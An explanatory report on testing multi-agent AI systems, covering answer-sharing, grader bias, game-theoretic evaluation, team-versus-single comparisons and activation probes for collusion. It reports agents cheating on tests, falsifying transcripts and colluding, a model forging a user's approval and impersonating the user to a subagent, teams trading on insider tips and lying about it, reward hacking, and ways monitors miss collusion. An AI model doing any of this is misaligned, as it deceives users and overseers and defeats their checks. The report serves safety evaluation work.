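If agents can share answers during a test, their average score is not a measure of one agent's ability, though a developer who believes they are isolated may treat it that way. Suppose each of ten agents has a 30% chance of solving any given task, independently of the others. The chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If they all post their answers where the others can read them, each agent could score 97%. Copies of one model tend to solve the same tasks, so the gain from sharing would be smaller.

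The inflated score would greatly overstate what one agent can do but might be about right for a group of ten. A developer who doesn't know that the agents are communicating can't tell whether it has measured one agent or the group. Communication can also lower scores. In July, some of OpenAI's agents put their own runs at risk to gather information for the others.

Running the agents one after another doesn't guarantee isolation. In the tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, later agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online. An agent's result could therefore depend on the order in which the agents ran.

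Testers normally read transcripts to find out how an agent got its score, but agents in the July incident had falsified parts of theirs. Records can also be misleading when nobody has altered a log. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a destructive operation and satisfied the check by quoting an approval the user had never written. A reviewer who read only the record of that check would have concluded that the user had consented, and would have to compare the quotation with what the user wrote to find the deception.

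### Responsibility and the grader

Most graders score one agent's run at a time, which works badly when several agents each contribute part of a harm. A natural way to assign responsibility is to remove one agent and see whether the harm still happens. Suppose one agent reads confidential files and another emails them to an outsider. Removing either prevents the leak, so by this method each is fully responsible. Now suppose two more agents stand ready to send the email if the first sender doesn't. If the first sender is removed, the leak still happens, so by this method that agent is not responsible, even though it sent the email.

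Looking for the agent with bad intentions doesn't always work, because the agent that acts may have been deceived. Anthropic found such a case while monitoring its staff's use of Fable 5.1. A user had told Fable 5.1 to "post", and it asked a subagent, an agent it had started to help with the work, to post a code review. The subagent refused because a message from another agent did not amount to the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a message written in the user's name, which falsely claimed that the user had written the review and its comments.

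A safeguard blocked the command. If it had gone through, the new subagent would have posted the review in good faith. A test that gave the subagent the same message would mark it correct for obeying, and a grader that read only its transcript would find nothing wrong. Anthropic found this and similar workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. It also reports that Fable 5.1 may distort what users want slightly more often when it instructs subagents, though changes in Anthropic's instructions could explain the difference.

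The grader may itself be a model, and it may favour the agents it grades. All seven models in the shutdown study that Rogelberg describes protected another model, and the model that read the July transcripts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in them. A grader that runs on the same model as the agent may also miss the same errors. Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family, and notes that developers usually use a different model already but seldom one from a different family.

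The evidence for solidarity is mixed, however. A quarter of DeepMind's agents reported the cheating. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review a draft of its alignment assessment for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 found no material misrepresentation, but it listed several things the draft did not mention, including gaps in the tests. Because Mythos 5 is the evaluated model's predecessor, its favourable verdict is weaker evidence than its criticisms.

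Agents also adapt to graders. At the start of Mythos 5.1's reinforcement learning, most of the longer programming runs contained reasoning about a grader the prompt had not mentioned. In exercises meant to teach good behaviour, the rate was around 5% by the end of training. Thinking about a grader isn't misconduct, and Anthropic doesn't believe it usually leads to cheating. But Anderson warns that adding another model as a grader won't fix misconduct that still earns a high reward. Training would then push agents to hide it better or collude against the grader.

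### What developers test

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, starts from evaluations of individual models. The results go into each model's system card and into broader risk reports. The cards have recently begun to include tests of groups of agents, but mainly to measure performance.

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of two arrangements. In one, five or ten agents worked as peers, with one of them as the lead. In the other, a lead agent could start any number of subagents. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. It was also almost six times as fast as one agent with a large budget. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, a team of five reached 0.6 in less than half the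 time one agent needed.

These tests compare score, speed, tokens and cost. Anthropic checked the BrowseComp runs for leaked answers, but the section on groups has no measure of safety. It does not report whether the agents deceived one another or whether the teams kept to limits that a single agent would have respected. The subagents saw only the lead's instructions, not the original task, which is the situation in which Shen and colleagues saw ethical constraints disappear. The same runs could have been a useful safety test if the tasks had included such constraints.

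Anderson's August survey found that, apart from these tests, the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card was Vending-Bench Arena, the competition in which Claude models fixed prices. Anthropic included a Vending-Bench result in its June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the tables of contents of its July and September cards don't list the test. The September card again lists its multi-agent tests under capabilities.

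Group incidents have also affected Anthropic's view of risk. In September it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anderson considers Anthropic's August risk report thoughtful and its estimates broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates the danger of many agents failing together.

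Practice may be changing. In November, Anthropic released another card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card, has the heading "The Anti-Swarm" among the alignment results, which suggests that Anthropic now treats at least some group behaviour as a question of safety as well as performance.

### What official guidance offers

Official reports identify the problem more clearly than they explain how to test for it. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists correlated failure among agents that share a model as a known concern.

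Australia's government commissioned two reports from Gradient Institute that divide the problem by who controls the agents. The first, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), covers agents that one organisation configures and deploys. It identifies six failure modes and examines whether assessments measure what they are supposed to measure. The department emphasises the report's advice to test in stages, from controlled simulations to monitored pilots.

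The second report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), covers agents that meet across organisational boundaries. Their interactions are harder to test because a company can't put a competitor's agents in its own laboratory. Gradient Institute's *New report on risks and controls for AI agents* explains that each further tier of the framework adds new kinds of failure, and that the controls for them depend increasingly on shared frameworks and public infrastructure that no single company can provide. It lists methods for multi-agent evaluation among the open problems. A company that follows the report will have a better idea of what could go wrong, but will still have to devise many of its own tests.

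Others are calling for tests of how agents interact. Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* asks for evaluations and sandboxes that cover conflict, collusion and hostile influence. It also asks for standard identities for agents, which would make it easier to trace who did what. Tech Policy Press' *A wakeup call for governance of multiagent AI interactions* reports that government AI safety institutes are starting to develop ways to evaluate interactions between agents. It adds that formal standards are due to replace the EU's Code of Practice for AI providers by 2027, which could be an opportunity to include these methods.

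### The case for testing one agent at a time

Single-agent tests have advantages, most obviously that they take fewer resources. A tester with ten models needs ten tests to examine each alone, but could form 715 different groups of four from them if a group may contain several copies of one model. Each group also uses four agents at once. Because the members of a group influence one another, their results are correlated, and the whole group may count as little more than one observation. The DeepMind experiment used 100 agents and would need many repetitions to give a reliable rate of cheating.

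A test with one agent is also easier to repeat, because the tester can restore the same starting point, change one sentence and see what happens. In a live group, a small change by one agent alters what all the others see, and two runs soon have little in common. Testing one agent at a time also stops agents from sharing answers, if the isolation works. Contact between agents under test is then a reason to improve and check the isolation, but not by itself a reason to test groups.

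Defenders of these tests can also answer the first problem, because a tester can place one real agent among scripted ones. Much of the evidence on retaliation came from tests with scripted opponents, and the lying scout in Anthropic's test was scripted too. A tester could script a colleague that shares a way to cheat, and see whether the real agent uses it, ignores it or reports it.

In a simple game, tests of a single agent could in principle settle how it behaves among others. An agent's behaviour in a group depends on how it responds to what it has seen. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent might have to choose after any of about 350,000 possible histories of play. A tester who knew its response to each of them could calculate how it would fare against any opponent, without running the two together. An agent that reacts only to the last few moves would need far fewer tests.

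The method fails when agents can write to one another, because there is no practical limit to the messages an agent might receive and the tester has to guess which ones matter. A tester preparing a script before July 2026 would probably not have thought of the recruiters' appeal to agents that had nothing left to lose. The agents arrived at that argument through days of exchanges, and a script can replay it now only because a real group produced it first.

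Single-agent tests do better at finding tendencies that a group would amplify. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some exercises rewarded models for getting past login screens without being given a password. It then tested its production models one at a time on similar tasks, and all tried to guess or find credentials in every run. An audit found that about half of the computer-use exercises rewarded cheating or left openings for it, and Anthropic removed those from future training until it could improve them. The July agents apparently found one another while looking for ways to cheat, so making individual agents less inclined to cheat should leave fewer to form such a group.

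But the rates that these tests produce need a different reading when many agents run at once. On one large set of programming exercises, Mythos 5.1 cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of training runs, the lowest rate of any Claude model that Anthropic compared. If 1,000 independent agents each had that chance of finding a working exploit, the probability that at least one would find it is

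1 − 0.9994¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

If an agent that can't communicate with others discovers a way to cheat, only its own run is affected, but in a group like DeepMind's, one discovery may be enough for many agents to cheat. Estimating how much a group will cheat therefore still requires the single-agent rate, but it also requires the chance that other agents will copy the discovery. A tester can only partly learn that chance from scripts.

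Simulated agents in a test also have to be convincing, because a model that recognises a scripted colleague may treat it differently from a real one. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines a figure from Anthropic's November card. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked an awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

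Tests of whole groups face this difficulty too. Real agents may make a simulated office more believable, but the office is still simulated. *Agents of Chaos* criticises existing agent safety tests in general as often too constrained and hard to relate to real deployments. Adding more agents to an artificial task would not change that.

How far an operator can rely on single-agent tests therefore depends on where the agent will work. The operator can learn a lot from them if the agent chooses from a short list of actions and interacts with other agents only through prices or bids, provided the tester tries enough kinds of co-player. The tests are much less adequate for hundreds of copies that share files and can message one another. Anderson argues that, for such groups, evidence that a model has no stable hidden goal is not enough to show that it is safe.

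## Methods for testing groups of agents

To learn how copies of a model will behave together, a developer has to run some of them together. It also has to decide who else to include in the group, what to compare the group with, and how far a result applies to larger groups.

### Placing an agent among strangers

Agents that cooperate well with the partners they trained with may do badly with others. Melting Pot, a set of tests for agents that learn by trial and error, checks for this by changing the co-players while keeping the game the same. A developer trains a population of agents in a game, and the tester then mixes some of them with a background population they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents already know the game, so a poor result points to the unfamiliar co-players. The original paper, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with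 Melting Pot* (2021), describes about 85 test scenarios. The researchers used machine learning to help create them and expected to add stronger co-players as the technology improved.

The Concordia contest applied the idea to language models in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of situation: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, deciding whether to strike, negotiating an alliance between villages, and playing games on a reality show. Twenty-five teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2, and the teams wrote only the software around it, such as a memory system. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers scored the agents on 14 unseen ones.

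In some scenarios the agent was a resident, meaning its copies outnumbered the organisers' agents. In others it was a visitor, and the organisers' agents were the majority. The seven-player public goods game from the earlier experiments shows why a tester needs both. A free-rider visiting six contributors ends with 47 tokens, while a contributor in its place would end with 32. But if six free-riders are the residents and one contributor visits, each free-rider ends with about 25. A test that placed agents only as visitors and counted only their own tokens would give the free-rider a higher score than the contributor.

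Recording the group's total also shows the loss from free-riding. The seven players have 224 tokens in total if everyone contributes, 212 with one free-rider and 152 with six. The Concordia organisers dealt with this problem by choosing situations in most of which an agent can do well only by finding gains for others too. In other situations, a tester should report both the agent's total and the group's.

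The contest agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the worst possible score (0) to the best (1), and only five clearly beat a simple baseline agent. They did worse in situations that the organisers had labelled in advance as requiring persuasion, negotiation or the enforcement of norms. The labels overlap heavily, though. Every kind of situation except haggling carried the persuasion label, so scores for persuasion may have been lower partly because haggling was easier.

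Several teams also reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests that they had tuned their agents to the public scenarios. Hidden scenarios are meant to expose such tuning. The scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform, since these are far more capable than Gemma 2.

### Filling in a payoff table

Empirical game-theoretic analysis can help predict which agents operators will keep using once they see the results. Researchers choose a short list of strategies, run every combination many times, put the average payoffs in a table and look for its equilibria. *Decentralized Role Assignment in Multi-Agent Teams via Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) calls this table a meta-game, because choosing a whole strategy counts as a single move. With language models, a strategy can be a model and its prompt. Tewolde and colleagues publish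 tables in which each player chooses the model that will play for it.

Suppose two operators can each choose between two models for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of sellers A and B. Copier cooperates first and then repeats the other's last move, while Defector always defects. Running every pairing gives these totals (the first operator's comes first):

| | Second operator uses Copier | Second operator uses Defector |
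|---|---|---|
| First operator uses Copier | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| First operator uses Defector | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Both operators using Copier is an equilibrium, and so is both using Defector. An operator who switched alone would cut its total from 30 to 14 in the first case and from 10 to 9 in the second. These are the only equilibria in which neither operator chooses at random. In a large market where agents meet at random, let p be the share of operators using Copier. Copier then averages 9 + 21p and Defector 10 + 4p, so Copier does better once p is above 1/17, or about 6%. If operators switch to whatever earns more, a market that starts above that share should become more cooperative.

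Real models vary from run to run, so each entry in the payoff table is an estimate. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) proves that if no entry is wrong by more than ε, no agent can gain more than 2ε in the real game by leaving an equilibrium of the table. The bound is 2ε because the table may overstate the payoff from staying by ε and understate the payoff from switching by ε.

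In the example, the equilibrium with two Defectors depends on a difference of one point, so errors of just over half a point could create or hide it. If totals had a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, measuring one entry to within half a point with 95% confidence would take about 400 runs. The equilibrium with two Copiers depends on a difference of 16 points, and it would take much larger errors to hide it.

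A missing strategy is harder to deal with than a noisy entry, because more runs of the original table would never reveal its effect. Suppose a third model plays like Copier but always defects in the last round, much as Gemini 3 Pro did. Against Copier it earns 32, more than a second Copier would, so two Copiers are no longer in equilibrium.

Testing every possible strategy is not an option either, because the number of combinations grows quickly. If the agents are interchangeable and a group may contain several copies of one model, the number of different groups is:

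| | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 models | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 models | 15 | 70 | 1,001 |
| 10 models | 55 | 715 | 92,378 |

Ten models can form about 4.3 trillion different groups of 100 agents. If each agent has a different role, the number of combinations is the product of the number of strategies for each role, as *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) explains. Ten models in ten roles therefore give 10 billion combinations. Giving every model a second prompt doubles the number of strategies for each role before they are multiplied.

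Empirical game-theoretic analysis is well established for simpler programs. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) cites work on topics as varied as supply-chain trading and clearing debris from space. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) applies the method to pricing programs and runs each pair from several starting states, so that one unusual starting state does not determine the result. The method's predictions about a market are less certain than its mathematics, because operators also choose models for their cost, speed and familiarity.

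### Comparing a team with one agent

Shen and colleagues used a paired design when they compared single agents with teams of the same model. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same design to study insider trading.

In one simulation, an agent manages a firm's portfolio and receives a private tip about a coming merger. It decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager and answers a direct question about what it knew. In the team version, one agent gathers information, a second recommends a strategy and a third makes the trade and writes the report. No prompt instructs the agents to use or hide the tip. The researchers tested seven open models under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, running each combination 100 times.

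| | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept lying when asked, if it had hidden the reason | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams were about twice as likely as single agents to trade, but teams that had traded were hardly more likely to lie about it than single agents that had. When the firm's survival was at stake, 41.5% of single agents traded, compared with 95.6% of teams. Safeguards for such teams should therefore concentrate on the decision to trade.

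The comparison doesn't show which part of teamwork caused the difference. The team splits up the work, discusses it and produces more text, and the trading agent receives a colleague's recommendation. A single agent that wrote out all three roles in turn would help separate these causes, and Shen and colleagues included a similar control. The team and the single agent should also have the same reasoning budget. The 14,000 runs on each side make the rates precise for this merger scenario, but they are much weaker evidence about other tasks.

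### Taking something away

Paired designs can show that being in a group affects how agents behave, and removal tests help researchers find out why. In a removal test, a researcher takes away a communication channel, a member or the memory of past rounds, then repeats the run.

Suppose three sellers keep prices high and have both a private channel and a memory of past prices. If prices stay high when the researcher removes either one alone, both may still matter, because sellers can find out who undercut last time either by asking one another or by remembering. The researcher has to remove both to find out whether the cartel needs at least one of them. With three features to remove, a full test has eight conditions, one for each combination.

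The effect of cutting a communication channel also depends on when it is cut. Sellers may fail to agree on a price if it is cut from the start, but if it is cut halfway through, they may keep to the price they already agreed. Removing a member changes the incentives of the rest because the group is smaller, so it is usually better to replace the member with a neutral agent.

Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the model behind one of two agents and found less overlap between the two agents' failures in all six comparisons. They also kept one same-model pair unchanged in every condition and found no change in its overlap in any of 15 comparisons. This makes it more likely that the new model, rather than some other difference between the conditions, caused the drop.

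Accidental removals are much harder to interpret than deliberate ones. The July attack's coordinators, for example, were lost at the same time as many other agents. A researcher with a saved copy of the group could have stopped only the coordinators in some runs and the same number of randomly chosen agents in others.

### Looking inside the models

Agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, so a monitor that only reads their conversation may miss collusion. A monitor can instead use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe learns to recognise a pattern in these activations.

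Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on four open models. In their training scenarios, a committee of four agents chose between two options, and in half the runs two members had secret orders to push the worse one. After discarding runs in which the pair did not collude, the researchers had 36 collusive runs and 50 honest ones. The probe gave each agent a score, and the researchers tried five ways of combining such signals to judge whether the group was colluding. One used the highest score, and another compared the two highest-scoring agents with the other two.

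They then tested the probes, without retraining, on six other kinds of scenario, such as sabotaged code reviews and stock manipulation, and on a blackjack game where one player secretly signalled to another. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

| | Committees | Six other kinds of scenario | Blackjack |
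|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The blackjack result is impressive because reading the conversation failed to identify collusion in that game. Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game as collusion when told to look for suspicious behaviour.

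The table makes the probes look more dependable than they are, because each entry uses whichever of the five methods worked best, while an operator would have to choose a method before knowing how well it worked. On the six other kinds of scenario, the best method for GPT-OSS was no better than chance for Qwen. Collusion was also harder to detect in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents, the best score on those scenarios was between 0.64 and 0.74, depending on how many colluded.

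A monitor that runs all the time also needs a very low false alarm rate. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama caught only 38% of collusive runs outside the committees and blackjack. If one run in 1,000 were collusive, 100,000 runs would produce 38 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

The probes may also detect that an agent received a secret order, rather than that it decided to collude. In the training data, every colluder had received such an order and no honest agent had. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) therefore added agents that received the same order and refused it. A probe trained by the Oxford method could not distinguish these agents from colluders (0.46). The Oxford team had checked that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents, but this check could not have exposed the problem because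 none of those agents had received an order.

Mohsin and Rahman's best probe separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the agents' orders and private messages from the text the model was processing. They trained another probe on agents that all received the same prompt and could choose whether to collude. It still scored 0.73 after the same removal, so activations do carry some information about the decision. However, it caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

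They also tested whether the model uses the pattern the probe had learned. Erasing that pattern from the colluders' activations reduced the share of successful attempts from 41% to 26%, while erasing a random pattern had no such effect. The model therefore seems to use this pattern when it colludes, even if the pattern represents having a secret goal more than deciding to act on it.

A probe that detects secret orders would be useful against an outsider who hijacks an agent, but it might not have helped much in July, when nobody had ordered the agents to attack. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on pairs of agents that sometimes approved each other's work without being told to and without being able to check it. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best scored 0.73. The researchers do not know how many of these approvals were deliberate and how many were due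 to poor judgement.

Only someone with access to a model's activations can use these methods. Developers can monitor their own models and anyone can monitor an open one, but a company that rents a closed model cannot. No single company is likely to have this access to every agent in a market.

### Training against collusive deception

Onyame and colleagues also tried to train the deception away. They first fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to an earlier lie, none of which involved trading. Each model then wrote its own answers, and at every word the training moved its probabilities for the next word towards those of a small model that had already had honesty training.

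| Runs in which the deception persisted | One agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 62% |
| After the honesty examples | 16% | 30% |
| After both steps | 6% | 15% |

The gains transferred from general honesty to a trading task the models had not seen in training, and from single conversations to teams. The models also made fewer trades on the tip. The simulation records trades whatever the agents say, so better concealment can't explain the result. The models kept most of their ability, and the largest loss was about 3 percentage points on a test of school mathematics.

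But the training didn't remove the effect of being in a team. Before training, teams were twice as likely as single agents to keep up the deception, and after it they were two and a half times as likely. When the firm's survival was threatened, 28% of teams still kept up the deception. The second step didn't always help. Among teams of a small Llama model that faced a high risk of being caught, the share that traded on the tip rose from 15% after the first step to 20% after the second.

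All these figures come from one simulated firm, so they do not show whether the training would stop a price cartel or agents that cheat on a test. In those cases agents may cooperate without lying, so honesty training might have little to correct. The researchers could find out by running the trained models in one of the simulated markets where untrained models keep prices high.

### Choices that remain open

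Testers have not yet agreed on how to choose co-players, the other agents in a test. Copies of the same model are an obvious choice because many operators run them together, but a test should also include other developers' models and agents that try to exploit or recruit the others. With a separate score for each kind of co-player, operators could weight the scores by how often they expect their own agents to meet each kind. Testers would also need to update the set as new models appear and developers tune their agents to the existing co-players.

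Predicting the behaviour of thousands of agents from a test with ten is even harder, because a small test can miss problems that spread only in large groups. Suppose an agent that discovers a way to cheat has a 2% chance of passing it on to each of the others. In a group of ten, it passes the method to 0.18 others on average, and the cheating usually dies out. In a group of 1,000, it passes the method to about 20 others, each of which can spread it further.

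An agent's chance of influencing any given other agent may fall in a large group if each agent reads only a limited number of messages. Testers could measure how many others each agent influences in groups of 10, 30, 100 and 300, and see whether the number levels off. If it is still rising at 300, they have little basis for predicting it in a group of 1,000.

It is also unclear which test results should block a release. One possible rule is that a team of agents must behave at least as well as a single agent, but a model that behaves equally badly in both settings would pass. For serious harm, such as attacking another company's systems, a developer might refuse to accept even one case. That rule encourages developers to test less, since fewer runs are less likely to reveal a case, unless someone fixes the number of runs in advance.

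Testing would require many runs. If 20 independent groups all behave well, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 groups without a failure, which means 30,000 agents if each group has 100. A developer that cannot run that many could release the model with a limit on how many copies may contact one another, and raise the limit as it tests larger groups.
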